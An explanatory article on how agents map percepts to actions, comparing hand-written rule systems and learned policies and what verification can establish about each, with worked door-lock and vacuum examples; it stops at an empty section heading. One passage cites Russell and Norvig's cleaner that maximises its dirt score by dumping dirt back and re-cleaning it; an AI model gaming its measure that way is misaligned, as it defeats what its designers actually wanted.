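# How agents turn percepts into actions: hand-written rules, learned policies and how far each can be verified

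## Percepts, actions and the program that connects them

In artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them. Examples include a thermostat, a delivery robot, a filter that drops or forwards network packets, and a language model that reads email and calls software tools. Each has a program that takes in what the sensors deliver and returns an action. The part of the program that picks the action is called the policy. People can write the program by hand as conditions paired with actions, which makes it a rule system. They can also set its parameters by training on data or reward, which produces a learned policy, usually a neural network. In an LLM agent, the policy is a large language model that reads a text history and issues tool calls.

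A rule system and a learned policy can behave identically and still differ greatly in what anyone can establish about them beforehand. That difference hardly matters for a vacuum cleaner, but it does for a system that opens doors, approves payments or runs commands on a server, because an adversary may control part of what the system senses and may need only one wrong action to succeed.

### The function and the program

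The usual definitions come from Russell and Norvig, in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. A percept is what the agent's sensors or input channels deliver at one moment. The percept sequence is everything the agent has perceived so far, in order. Write P for the set of possible percepts, P* for the set of all finite sequences of them, and A for the set of actions. The agent function is then a mapping

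f: P* → A

with an action for every percept sequence the agent could ever receive. The agent program is the concrete code, with its memory, that computes an agent function on some machine. The inputs differ: f takes the whole history, while the program gets only the current percept, since nothing else arrives from outside. If an action ought to depend on something that happened earlier, the program must have stored it.

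An agent's function and its program are easy to confuse, and confusing them causes many errors. Many programs can implement the same function, some short and readable and others enormous. A program determines a function only once the machine is specified. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, write Agent(l, M) for the function that program l computes on machine M. They include M because their function specifies what the agent does at each time step, including doing nothing while it is still computing. If the same code runs on a slower machine, some actions arrive after the next percept, so the function changes. They give the example of tournament chess on a personal computer, where a program that searched every line to the end of the game would pick the best move in each position but lose on time.

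### A vacuum cleaner with two squares

Russell and Norvig's standard illustration is a world of two squares, A and B, each clean or dirty. The agent perceives which square it is in and whether there is dirt there, so there are four possible percepts. It can move left, move right, suck up dirt or do nothing. One sensible agent function is to suck if the square is dirty and otherwise go to the other square. Written out as a table, it begins like this:

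| Perceived so far | What the agent does next |
|---|---|
| in A, dirt | sucks |
| in B, dirt | sucks |
| in A, no dirt | moves right |
| in B, no dirt | moves left |
| in A, no dirt; then still in A, no dirt | moves right |
| in A, no dirt; then in B, dirt | sucks |

The table needs a row for every percept sequence of every length. If the agent runs for 10 steps, that is 4 + 4² + ... + 4¹⁰ = 1,398,100 rows, and for 20 steps it is about 1.5 trillion. Three rules produce the same behaviour: if the square is dirty, suck; otherwise, if in A, move right; otherwise, move left. The rules are shorter than the table almost entirely because they ignore past percepts, which leaves four cases however long the agent runs.

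Most functions cannot be written this compactly. With four actions available for each row, there are about 2 to the power of 2.9 trillion different 20-step tables. A machine with eight megabytes of program memory can hold at most 2 to the power of 67 million different programs. So almost no function on 20-step histories has a program that fits in that machine, and the functions people manage to build are the rare ones regular enough for short code to compute.

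The fifth row of the table applies when the agent perceives a clean square A twice in succession. An agent that follows the three rules doesn't normally reach this row, because it moves right from a clean square A and its next percept comes from B. The agent and its environment form a closed loop, in which each action changes the next percept, so the agent encounters only a small part of the table. The function also covers the remaining rows, which apply when a wheel slips or somebody feeds the location sensor false readings.

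With realistic sensors, a table that lists an action for every percept sequence is physically impossible to build. Russell and Norvig consider an automated taxi with a single camera that delivers 30 frames a second at 640 by 480 pixels and 24 bits of colour. For an hour of this video, the number of rows in the table would have roughly 240 billion digits. A table for chess would need at least 10¹⁵⁰ rows, while the observable universe has fewer than 10⁸⁰ atoms. Russell and Norvig add that even if a table were small enough to store, the designer would still have no guidance on how to fill it in.

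The same arithmetic applies to language models. In *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) treat a model with a vocabulary of T tokens (words or pieces of words) and a window of K tokens as a process that moves among roughly Tᴷ states, one for each text that fits in the window. For GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, the table of possible moves has about 10⁹⁶³² nonzero entries, which is too many to ever write out. The model was trained on 5 × 10¹¹ tokens of text. They also trained a toy model with two symbols and a window of three, and wrote out its complete table by running all 14 possible inputs.

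### What a program has to remember

A program that cannot store its whole history keeps a summary of it. Call the summary the state s. When a percept p arrives, the program updates the state and then acts on the result:

s' = u(s, p), a = g(s').

In *Agents and Environments*, Poole and Mackworth (2023) use a close variant in which the program chooses its command from the old state and the new percept together. Their example is a household agent that buys toilet paper in bulk when the price drops below 90% of its 20-day average. To compute this average exactly, the program must store 20 prices. It can save memory by storing only a running estimate and adjusting it towards each new price, but this weights recent prices more heavily and so computes a slightly different function. Engineers regularly make such trade-offs, often without recording that the function has changed.

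A deterministic program without memory cannot perform some tasks. If the vacuum cleaner has no location sensor, its only percepts are Dirty and Clean. It should suck on Dirty, but on Clean a deterministic program without memory must always make the same choice. If it always moves left, it gets stuck forever when it starts in square A, and if it always moves right, it gets stuck when it starts in B. Russell and Norvig point out that choosing by coin flip gets it to the other square in two steps on average. A program with one bit of memory can get there reliably by alternating left and right on successive Clean percepts, which takes at most two moves from either start.

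When the set of percepts is finite, we can say exactly how much memory a program needs. Call two histories equivalent if the agent function gives the same action after both, and continues to do so whenever the same further percepts follow. A program with finite memory can compute the function if and only if the histories fall into finitely many equivalence classes. If a program has n states, any two histories that leave it in the same state lead to the same actions whenever the same percepts follow, so there are at most n classes. Conversely, if there are finitely many classes, a program can use the class as its state. Equivalent histories stay equivalent when the same percept follows both, so the update u is well defined, and all histories in a class call for the same action, so g is well defined too. In the 1950s, John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved the corresponding theorem for automata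 that recognise languages.

The original vacuum cleaner has three classes, one for each action it uses. An alarm that must arm itself whenever the building is empty, with "someone entered" and "someone left" as its percepts, has infinitely many. Histories that leave different numbers of people inside belong to different classes, because it takes a different number of departures to empty the building, and the number of people has no upper limit. A legal limit of 200 occupants leaves only 201 head counts to track, provided the designer also decides what the alarm does when the percepts report a 201st person or a departure from an empty building. A burglar who can trip the door sensor could exploit a poor choice here.

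When sensors are unreliable, the natural summary is a belief state, a probability distribution over the hidden states of the world. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, split the agent into a state estimator, which maintains the belief, and a policy, which acts on it. Let b(w) be the probability that the world is in state w. After action a and percept p the estimator computes

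b'(w') = O(p | w', a) × Σ T(w' | w, a) b(w) ÷ N,

where the sum runs over all w, T gives the chance that the action turns w into w', O gives the chance of the percept in the new state, and N scales the results so that they add up to one. If the estimator has T, O and the starting probabilities right, nothing else in the agent's past carries further information about the current state of the world.

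Kaelbling and colleagues give an example in which a tiger is behind one of two doors. Opening the tiger's door scores −100, opening the other scores 10, and listening scores −1 and indicates the tiger's side correctly 85% of the time. Opening a door without listening scores −45 on average, so the agent should listen first. One growl from the left raises the probability that the tiger is there from 0.5 to 0.85, and a second raises it to about 0.97. A growl from the right cancels one from the left. If the agent starts with no information, the best policy is to listen until one side leads by two growls. The agent can therefore use a counter with five values instead of the unlimited memory that a continuum of probabilities might seem to require. If listening is only 65% reliable, the agent has to wait for a lead of five, so the counter needs more values. Kaelbling and colleagues note that no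 bound is known in advance on how large such a controller must be for a problem of a given size.

Belief states can be computed only if T and O are known. Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, give a test for other summaries. A summary loses nothing if it is enough to predict both the expected reward of each action and its own next value. Belief states pass this test, but a window of the last few percepts, which is commonly used by agents that learn without a model of their environment, generally does not.

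In *Minimal Markovization via Stable Quotients in Holonomy-Cover Decision Processes*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) find the smallest sufficient memory for a family of problems in which every visible move reshuffles a hidden mode in a fixed way. They merge hidden modes that no present or future reward can distinguish, which reduces one test environment from 216 states to 25. They also prove that logs are not always enough to determine which modes belong together, because two different environments can produce statistically identical logs if the agent that generated them never tried the action that distinguishes the environments.

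Russell and Norvig classify agent programs by how they get from percept to action. A reflex agent responds only to the current percept, typically using condition-action rules. A model-based agent also keeps a state, which it updates using a model of how the world changes. Goal-based agents look ahead for actions that lead to a desired situation, utility-based agents pick the action with the best expected score, and a learning agent revises any of these parts based on feedback. All of them compute the same kind of mapping from percepts to actions, and the code doesn't always show which type an agent is. *General agents contain world models* (2025) shows that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals, an observer can extract a model of the environment from its policy, even if nobody built one in.

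### Inspecting, testing and bounding

There are three ways to find out what a policy will do. Inspecting it means reading the program to predict its behaviour. Testing it means running it on samples and looking at the results. Bounding it means proving what it can never do.

Suppose somebody tampers with the vacuum cleaner by adding a step counter and a fourth rule that overrides the others and makes the machine do nothing from the millionth step onwards. Anyone who reads the four rules will spot the addition in seconds. Tests of a thousand steps each will all pass, however many are run. Testing every possible percept sequence is impractical, because at a million sequences a second it takes about thirteen days to test all those of 20 percepts and some 36,000 years to test all those of 30. An attempt to prove that the machine always sucks when it perceives dirt would fail, and the failure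 would lead to the extra rule.

A proof about an agent needs a specification, which is an exact statement of what the agent must or must not do. For the untampered cleaner with its three rules, one candidate is "never suck when the percept is Clean". The program has no memory, so checking four percepts is enough to verify its behavior for every possible history. "Never suck on a clean square" is a much stronger requirement because it refers to the floor, and the program has access only to the sensor. It holds if the dirt sensor is accurate, but someone who controls the sensor can cause a violation without changing the code.

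Specifications also differ in how much of a run they cover. The requirement that both squares be clean after three steps depends on both the agent and its world. The three rules meet it from all eight starting situations (two positions, four arrangements of dirt) as long as sucking works and clean squares stay clean. The cleaner that has no location sensor and always moves left on Clean also never sucks at the wrong moment, but it can leave square B dirty forever.

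None of this guarantees that the specification captures what people wanted. Russell and Norvig imagine scoring the cleaner by how much dirt it picks up in a shift. An agent can maximise that score by dumping the dirt back on the floor and cleaning it up again. A proof that this agent collects at least a kilogram a day would still be valid.

Verification means proving that a policy meets a specification on every input in a stated set. The proof covers only that set, so a proof that assumes accurate sensors does not apply when they give false readings. A counterexample is an input or run on which the specification fails, such as a run in which the cleaner starts in a clean square A, keeps moving left and never reaches the dirt in B. One counterexample refutes the claim, but passing tests confirm it only if they cover the whole set.

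A verifier is software that attempts such proofs. It is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. Trying every input in a finite set is both sound and complete, but usually impractical for the reasons of size above, so practical verifiers analyze large sets of inputs at once. Many of them give up completeness for speed and sometimes return no verdict on a true property, which can leave the engineer with hours of extra work or a redesign. Unsoundness is worse where security is at stake, because an attacker can then find a counterexample to a property that was reported as proved.

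Memory also limits what can be verified. Poole and Mackworth note that a controller with an unbounded number of states can compute anything a Turing machine can. For programs that powerful, no verifier can be both sound and complete for every specification of behaviour. With finitely many states and percepts, this obstacle disappears in principle, because a verifier can check every pair of state and percept. The remaining difficulty is the number of pairs, which is four for the cleaner with one stored bit and two percepts but has thousands of digits for a language model's window.

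## Hand-written rules: how they choose an action and how they are checked

People who write a policy by hand usually start by reducing the percept to a few named conditions, such as "valid badge" or "fire alarm on". This often leaves few enough combinations for a person or a program to check them all. To be a policy, a list of conditions and actions must also specify what the program does when two conditions hold at once and call for opposite actions, or when none holds.

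Take a controller for an electric door lock. It gets three yes/no percepts: b means that somebody is presenting a valid badge, f that the fire alarm is on, and t that a sensor reports tampering with the lock. Its designers write three rules:

- Fire rule: if f, unlock.
- Tamper rule: if t, lock.
- Badge rule: if b and not t, unlock.

Each rule looks sensible on its own, but when f and t are both true, the door's action depends on a mechanism that isn't in any of the rules.

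### Match, resolve, act

The classic machinery is the production system, which ran many of the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s. It holds the current facts in a working memory, separate from the rules, and repeats a cycle:

1. Match: compare every rule's condition with working memory and collect the rules that fit, together with the facts that satisfy them. This collection is the conflict set.
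2. Resolve: pick one entry from the conflict set.
3. Act: carry out that rule's action, which may move something in the world or may only add and delete facts in working memory.

The cycle stops when the conflict set is empty or a rule halts it. Working memory serves as the state s from the previous section, and a single percept can trigger many internal cycles before the agent acts on its environment.

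OPS5, the language behind some of the largest rule bases of the 1980s, offers two strategies for the second step, LEX and MEA, and programmers can't write their own. LEX discards any entry that has already fired on the same facts. Among the rest, it prefers the entry with the most recent facts, then the one with the most tests in its condition, and breaks any remaining ties arbitrarily. MEA first compares the recency of the facts that match each rule's first condition, which programmers typically use for the current goal.

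Under LEX, whether the door ends up locked depends on when the signals arrive, although the rules contain nothing about timing. Suppose the fire alarm comes on and a tampering report follows before the next match step. The tampering report is newer, so the tamper rule fires first and locks the door. That rule can't fire again on the same fact, but the fire rule is still in the conflict set, so it fires on the next cycle and unlocks the door. If the two signals arrive in the opposite order, the door ends up locked. It also ends up locked if the alarm comes first but the system completes a cycle before the tampering report arrives, because each rule then fires as its signal comes in. An intruder who can set off the alarm therefore has some control over the outcome.

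Other designs settle the conflict with an ordered rule list. The program applies the first rule that matches and ignores the rest, as many firewalls do. Anyone can tell from the order what happens when f and t are both true, but moving one line can change the action.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed the subsumption architecture in 1986. Instead of a central list, it has layers of small state machines that run at once. A higher layer can block a lower layer's output, or replace its input, for a fixed time. In Brooks's early robots, the bottom layer avoided obstacles, the next made the robot wander and the third sent it toward distant places. If the designers of the door put the response to tampering in a layer above the response to fire, the "lock" signal overrides "unlock" while the timer runs. An engineer has to trace wires and timers to find out which signal takes effect.

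A behaviour tree, a design that spread from video games to robotics, sets priority by position. The program walks the tree from the root many times a second. At a selector node it tries the branches from left to right until one succeeds or reports that it is still running, and at a sequence node it runs them in order until one fails. If a selector has "fire? then unlock" to the left of "tampering? then lock", the tree behaves like a rule list with the fire rule on top.

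Belief-desire-intention (BDI) programs add commitment to plans. Their "beliefs" are stored facts, their "desires" are goals, and their "intentions" are plans already under way. Each plan has a triggering event, a condition on the beliefs and a series of steps. When an event arrives, the interpreter finds the plans that fit, picks one (often the first in the program text) and adds it to the intentions, which it advances a step at a time. Conflicts can arise when several plans fit the same event, or when the steps of different intentions are interleaved. For example, a fire plan might be "unlock, sound the horn, wait for the fire brigade, relock" and a tampering plan "lock, call the guard". Each is the only plan for its event, so if both events occur, the interpreter starts both plans, and the order in which it runs their steps determines whether the door is locked during the wait for the fire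 brigade.

### Eight cases, then thirty-two

With three yes/no percepts there are only eight cases, so the designers can write them all out:

| b | f | t | Rules that match | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | none | none given |
| yes | no | no | badge | unlock |
| no | yes | no | fire | unlock |
| no | no | yes | tamper | lock |
| yes | yes | no | badge, fire | unlock |
| yes | no | yes | tamper | lock |
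| no | yes | yes | fire, tamper | conflict |
| yes | yes | yes | fire, tamper | conflict |

The gap in the top row covers the door's situation for most of the day. If the lock holds its last position when it gets no command, the first valid badge of the morning opens the door, which then stays open until somebody tampers with it. A catch-all rule, "otherwise, lock", fixes this.

The two conflicts are harder. The fire rule presumably stands for the specification "the door is unlocked whenever the fire alarm is on", and the tamper rule for "the door is locked whenever the sensor reports tampering". Giving the fire rule priority breaks the tampering specification on both percepts and lets anyone who can pull a fire alarm open the door. Giving the tamper rule priority breaks the fire specification and lets anyone who can trip the sensor during a fire trap people inside. No policy can satisfy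 both specifications, because a door can't be locked and unlocked at once. The designers probably didn't notice that they had left open which specification the controller may break. People have to make that choice or change the problem, for instance by fitting a lock that always opens from the inside.

A program can check larger rule sets with logic. The rules are complete if at least one condition holds on every percept. For the original three rules to be complete, the formula "f, or t, or (b and not t)" must be a tautology, true whatever values its letters take. It isn't, because it is false when all three letters are false. The rules are consistent if no two rules with different actions can match together. The conditions "t" and "b and not t" exclude each other, so the tamper and badge rules never clash, but "f" and "t" can hold together.

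When each condition is just a list of required and forbidden percepts, it is quick to check whether two rules can match at the same time. They can unless one requires a percept that the other forbids. Checking completeness, meaning that at least one rule matches in every possible situation, is much harder in the worst case. The problem is coNP-complete, and every known algorithm takes exponential time on some inputs, though solvers can handle many large practical cases. Adding a catch-all rule guarantees completeness, but the check can then no longer reveal cases that the designers forgot.

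Suppose the designers now want the door to stop accepting badges after three refused ones in a row. The controller has to remember the number of consecutive refusals, c, from 0 to 3, so there are now 8 × 4 = 32 cases. Without a new rule, eight of these are conflicts, because the original two occur at each value of c. Adding the lockout rule, "if c = 3, lock", raises the total to eleven, which gives the designers three more cases to decide. The lockout rule conflicts with the fire rule when there is an alarm and no tampering, with or without a badge, and with the badge rule when somebody presents a valid badge and there is no alarm or tampering.

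Suppose the designers settle all of them and let the lockout rule override the badge rule. All 32 cases then have a sensible action, but the lockout can still fail if the program resets c to 0 on a valid badge and updates its memory before it picks an action, as in the scheme s' = u(s, p), a = g(s'). An intruder tries three invalid badges and then a stolen valid one. The stolen badge resets the count, so the lockout rule no longer applies and the door opens. The table has the right action for a valid badge with c = 3, but the program never reaches that case, so finding the bug requires a check that follows whole runs.

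### Case checks on real systems

*An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System* (Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, 1982) describes a case checker for ONCOCIN, a system that advised Stanford physicians on patients receiving experimental cancer treatments. Each ONCOCIN rule sets one parameter, such as a drug dose, in a stated context, such as a particular drug in a particular combination. ONCOCIN tries definitional rules first, then normal rules, then defaults, and uses the value from the first rule that succeeds.

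The checker groups rules that set the same parameter in the same context. For each group, it finds the conditions the rules use, lists every combination of their values and looks for four kinds of problem. In a conflict, two rules succeed in the same situation but give different results. In a redundancy, they give the same result. Subsumption is a redundancy in which one rule is a more restrictive version of the other. A rule is missing if no rule covers one of the combinations.

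In one worked example, seven rules set the dose of the drug Cytoxan within a combination known as CVP. They use three conditions: whether the patient's blood counts are high enough for an unreduced dose, whether this is the first chemotherapy cycle, and whether it is the first cycle since significant radiation. A check of the eight combinations of these conditions found one conflict, one redundancy and two gaps. The conflict concerned patients with low blood counts who were past their first chemotherapy cycle but in their first cycle after radiation. One rule gave them the smaller of 250 milligrams per square metre and their previous dose, while another reduced that figure further because of their blood counts. Both gaps also concerned patients with low blood counts.

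Suwa and colleagues considered only conflicts between rules to be certain errors. Redundant rules are harmless in ONCOCIN until someone edits one and forgets the other, but in a system that adds up evidence, they cause the same evidence to be counted twice. A rule may be missing because its combination of conditions makes no medical sense. The program therefore displays what it finds, and experts judge whether each finding is an error.

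Suwa and colleagues ran their checking program periodically while the team was building ONCOCIN. It found missing rules that the oncologist had overlooked, and conflicts and redundancies that mostly came from rules with the wrong context. Once it proposed a rule for a meaningless combination of conditions, and the resulting discussion showed that several yes/no conditions were really different values of a single one. The experts also found the program's tables much easier to read than the rules one by one. Suwa and colleagues give no totals, so it's hard to say what share of errors such a check catches. It can't catch a rule that is medically wrong but consistent with all the others. In *Checking a Knowledge-Based System for Consistency and Completeness*, Nguyen, Perkins and colleagues (1987) reported that their program CHECK, which also charts which rules depend on which, had analysed a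 wide variety of knowledge bases.

Software engineers applied the same idea to requirements documents, whose rules state what a program must do and are written before the program itself. *Automated Consistency Checking of Requirements Specifications*, by Heitmeyer, Jeffords and Labaw, describes an automated way to check requirements written as tables for missing cases, nondeterminism (two behaviours for one situation), type errors and circular definitions.

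Mats Heimdahl and Nancy Leveson tried it on a much larger system, TCAS II, which warns airliner pilots of nearby aircraft and advises them to climb or descend. Its requirements took the form of nested state machines, in which each transition between states has a condition. For every state, their method checks that no two transitions can apply at once and that every possible input has a response. The system had too many reachable states to list, so they analysed the specification in parts and used composition rules to extend the results to the whole. *On the analysis needs when verifying state-based software requirements*, an experience report on this line of work, describes the core of the analysis as deciding whether large Boolean expressions are tautologies, as with the door.

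The main practical problem was false alarms. Suppose one transition applies if x − y > 1200 and another if x ≤ y + 1200, where x and y are altitudes. Exactly one of these conditions holds for any pair of altitudes. A checker that treats the conditions as independent true/false variables will report a conflict, because both could be true, and a gap, because both could be false. Such a checker is sound, so a clean result can be trusted, but it isn't complete. When false alarms greatly outnumber real errors, engineers waste time on the false alarms and can miss the real errors.

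Newer tools avoid much of this with SMT solvers, programs that decide whether a formula, including any arithmetic in it, can be true. *Completeness and Consistency of Tabular Requirements* (Menghi, Balai and colleagues, 2024) uses them to check the if-then requirements tables of Simulink, a widely used engineering tool. The check runs before anything is implemented, when mistakes are easiest to fix.

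### Following whole runs

To find the lockout bug, a checker has to explore what the program can do over time. A model checker starts from the initial state, tries every possible percept, records each new state and repeats this from the new states until no more appear. If the badge reader can report no badge, a valid badge or a refused one, combining these readings with f and t gives 12 percepts. The program's state is a count from 0 to 3 and a door position, so there are at most 8 states and 8 × 12 = 96 transitions. Every run, however long, is a sequence of these transitions. The specification "after three refusals in a row, a valid badge does not open the door" fails on a run of four percepts, which the model checker returns as a counterexample.

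BDI programs are harder to explore because the state includes beliefs, goals and half-finished plans, and each BDI language has its own rules for selecting among them. In *Model checking agent programming languages*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2011) built what they describe as the first comprehensive verification system for programs in such languages. They placed a layer of shared definitions, the Agent Infrastructure Layer, between the languages and an existing model checker, so each language needs a translation into the layer instead of its own verifier. The model checker, NASA's Java PathFinder, runs a Java program, saves its state wherever the run could branch, and returns to try the other branches. Dennis and Farwer designed the BDI language Gwendolen partly to test this layer.

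*Automated Verification of Multi-Agent Programs*, by Bordini, Dennis and colleagues, reports experiments in which the combined system checked programs with several interacting agents. These experiments show only that such checking is viable, and the number of states can still make it impractical. Ten independent copies of the door controller have 8¹⁰ joint states, about a billion. A real BDI agent has far more than eight states, and the checker executes the language's interpreter as well as the agent's own plans.

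The specifications in this kind of work usually refer to the agent's beliefs. For the door, one might be "whenever the agent believes there is tampering, it eventually locks the door". The model checker can supply both true and false percepts, so a proof of this specification can hold even when the sensors are wrong. The proof does not show that the agent's belief matches what is happening at the lock.

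### Rule bases that grow

The number of interactions between rules grows faster than the number of rules. DEC, a computer manufacturer, used a production system named XCON to work out how the components of each customer's order fit together. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that XCON grew to 6,200 rules in seven years and that about half of them changed every year. That is roughly twelve changed rules every working day, in a set with 19 million pairs of rules. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it became increasingly hard to change, and DEC developed a new rule language, RIME, for its successor.

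People wrote all 6,200 of XCON's rules and could read any of them, but that didn't let them predict the effect of a change, partly because the rules' conditions also controlled the order of the work. For example, a rule about fitting a disc drive into a cabinet begins with a condition that names the current step of the configuration process, which stops the rule from firing at the wrong time. The order of the work therefore depends on facts that other rules add and delete, so somebody reading the disc rule alone can't tell when it will apply. ONCOCIN's rules fall into separate groups that a checker can tabulate one at a time. XCON's rules are much harder to separate because they affect one another through a shared working memory.

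A rule base might also be too large to write down. Researchers argued about this in the late 1980s in a dispute over universal plans, which are policies that specify an action for every situation an agent might meet on the way to its goal. In 1987, Schoppers had proposed in *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments* that a planner generate them in advance, so that a robot would have a response ready even if somebody sabotaged its work.

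Ginsberg, in *Universal Planning*, replied in 1989 with a counting argument. Suppose an agent has n yes/no sensors, whose readings can occur in any combination, and a on/off actuators. There are 2ⁿ situations with 2ᵃ possible responses to each, so there are (2ᵃ)^(2ⁿ) universal plans. If a plan is built as a circuit of g two-input logic gates, each gate has one of 16 types, and each of the 2g + a connections can start from any of g + n places, so there are at most 16ᵍ × (g + n)²ᵍ⁺ᵃ circuits. For there to be at least as many circuits as plans, g has to grow roughly as fast as 2ⁿ. With a single actuator, most plans for 20 sensors need about 31,000 gates, and most plans for 40 sensors need about 15 billion. Ginsberg accepted that an agent can store responses to all the reasonably likely situations, but it has to work out what to do in the others when they arise.

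*In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (Schoppers, 1989) treated the question as a trade-off between memory and time. Stored reactions take up memory but save the agent from having to think at the critical moment, and Schoppers argued for using more memory than Ginsberg would. *Estimating Reaction Plan Size* (Schoppers, 1994) gave a stronger answer. Ginsberg's count assumes that sensor readings are independent and that the plan is a typical function, but useful plans are far from typical. A world of N toy blocks has about Nᴺ situations, but the size of Schoppers's plans grew only in proportion to N³. For nine blocks, Nᴺ is 387 million and N³ is 729. The plans stay small because their rules use variables, so a single rule such as "if something is on top of the block that comes next, move it to the table" covers every block.

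*Penguins Can Make Cake* (Chapman, 1989) made the same point with a working program. Ginsberg had used stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake" as an example of a hard task. Chapman's program, Blockhead, copies any stack it is shown, and he demonstrated it with 45 blocks, which can be arranged in about 10⁵⁶ ways. Its decision circuit has 152 gates and acts correctly in every arrangement. Chapman also observed that Ginsberg's argument would rule out vision and business data processing, since an arbitrary function of a million pixels or records also needs an impossibly large circuit.

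I find the counterexamples convincing for the cases they cover, but they don't show that every problem has a compact plan.

In 1996, Jonsson and Bäckström's *On the Size of Reactive Plans* settled that more general question, under the standard complexity-theory assumption that the "polynomial hierarchy" does not collapse. The question was whether every planning problem has a universal plan that is small and fast (its size and running time grow only polynomially with the size of the problem) and reaches the goal whenever the goal is reachable.

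The proof turns logic puzzles into planning problems. For each n, it constructs one planning domain that can represent every formula of a certain type with n variables. The formula determines the starting situation, and the agent can reach the goal exactly when some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula. No solution takes more than 8n³ + 2n steps. A small, fast universal plan for this domain would therefore solve all these puzzles quickly, which the assumption rules out. Adding variables like Schoppers's or training the agent doesn't avoid this result, because it covers any mechanism of that size and speed. The problem becomes easy if the plan can be a huge decision tree, which answers quickly, or a compact planner that is allowed to run slowly. Whether a particular door, network or robot has a compact rule set depends on the structure of its task.

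### What the conditions rest on

Blockhead's circuit is small partly because its visual system, which isn't counted in the 152 gates, does so much. On request, that system finds a block with a given letter, or moves a marker a given distance and reports whether it is now over a block, the table or empty space. In Chapman's implementation it read the simulation's data directly, so it didn't have to interpret an image. Ginsberg had already complained that an earlier solution to the fruitcake puzzle relied on sensors designed for the purpose.

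Security rules often have the same structure. If a camera and a neural network that reports "intruder present" replace the door's tamper sensor, the rule "if intruder present, lock" is as short as before, and a checker can still cover every case. But if the network misses one intruder in fifty, the rule fails to respond to that intruder, and someone who learns what the network misses can get past it every time. The same problem arises when engineers place written rules around a learned policy and the rules depend on another learned component to recognise danger.

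How far rules can be verified also depends on the language they are written in. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem showing that, for programs in a general-purpose language, no algorithm can always decide whether the function a program computes has a given property, unless all such functions have the property or none do. Given any program Q that needs no input, one can write a door controller that responds to tampering by running Q to the end and then unlocking the door. This controller unlocks on tampering if and only if Q eventually stops. A verifier that could always decide whether a controller unlocks on tampering could therefore decide whether any such program stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

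A person can write that controller in a few lines, so hand-written rules can have this problem too. Engineers can still prove properties of many individual programs in general-purpose languages, but a method that always reaches an answer requires programs to be written in a restricted form. ONCOCIN's checker worked because each function in a rule's condition had a machine-readable description of when it succeeds, and because every parameter had a definite value. If the rules had called arbitrary Lisp code, the checker could not have built its tables. If a training algorithm filled in the door's 32 cases, the same check would still work on them.

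## Learned policies: how training fixes the mapping

Training can fill in a table like the door's, but engineers usually train a neural network instead. The network is a formula with thousands or billions of adjustable numbers, and it returns an action for every percept its inputs can express. Nobody has to list the cases, which solves the problem of size. The drawback is that the network also returns an action in cases that neither its designers nor its training data covered.

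### From a list of numbers to an action

A neural network takes its percept as a vector, which is a list of numbers. For the door this could be (b, f, t), with 1 for yes and 0 for no. For a camera it could be the brightness of every pixel. The numbers pass through layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its own weights, adds them up together with a constant, and applies a simple function to the total. A common choice for that function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

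ReLU(x) = max(0, x)

A ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. The network's last layer usually omits the ReLU and produces one score for each action. The policy then either takes the action with the highest score or turns the scores into probabilities and samples from them. The usual conversion, softmax, makes each action's probability proportional to e raised to that action's score, so scores of 2 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.12.

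Two units are enough for the original door if fire takes priority over tampering:

h₁ = max(0, f), h₂ = max(0, b − t)

score(unlock) = h₁ + h₂, score(lock) = 0.5

This network gives a sensible action in all eight cases, and a checker can confirm that by running them. Suppose new sensors report each signal's strength on a scale from 0 to 1. A fire reading of 0.3 with no badge leaves the door locked, as does a valid badge with a tampering reading of 0.7 and no sign of fire. But a fire reading of 0.3, a valid badge and a tampering reading of 0.7 together give an unlocking score of 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, and the door opens, although nobody decided that it should. The eight cases only settle what happens when every reading is 0 or 1, so the weights determine the action for all other readings.

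For any fixed pattern of which ReLUs return zero, the network reduces to weighted sums of its inputs, which are easy to analyse. But each extra ReLU can double the number of patterns, so a network with 300 ReLUs may have as many as 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

### Two ways to set the weights

Training usually starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts all of them slightly in the direction that improves a numerical measure. Here θ denotes the weights, and π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in state s, where s is either the current percept or a remembered state.

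In imitation learning, people record what a demonstrator does. The demonstrator can be a human driver, an older controller or a stronger model. Training then minimises the policy's disagreement with the recordings, typically

L(θ) = average of −log π(a* | s),

where a* is the demonstrator's action in state s. The loss is zero if the policy always gives that action a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

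In reinforcement learning there is no demonstrator. The designers write a reward function that scores each step, the policy acts, and training maximises the expected total

J(θ) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ...],

where γ is a number just below 1 that makes early rewards count slightly more than late ones. The expectation runs over everything that could happen when this policy acts, which is far too much to compute, so training estimates the best direction from sample runs. The policy-gradient update is

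θ ← θ + η × average of A(s, a) ∇log π(a | s).

Here η is the step size, and ∇log π(a | s) is the direction to move the weights to make action a more likely in state s. The advantage A(s, a) measures how much better the action is than the policy's average from that state. If unlocking the door does worse than average, its advantage is negative and the update makes unlocking less likely. The logarithm comes from the identity ∇π = π∇log π, which lets training estimate the slope of the expected reward by averaging over actions the policy sampled.

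*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) writes imitation and reinforcement learning as a single formula that averages a weight times log π(a | s). In imitation, the states and actions come from the demonstrator and every weight is 1. In reinforcement learning, they come from the policy's own runs and the weight is the advantage. A state that never comes up in training contributes nothing to the average. The policy's action there can still change, because all states share the same parameters, but no term in the formula guides that change toward the right action.

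### How imitators drift

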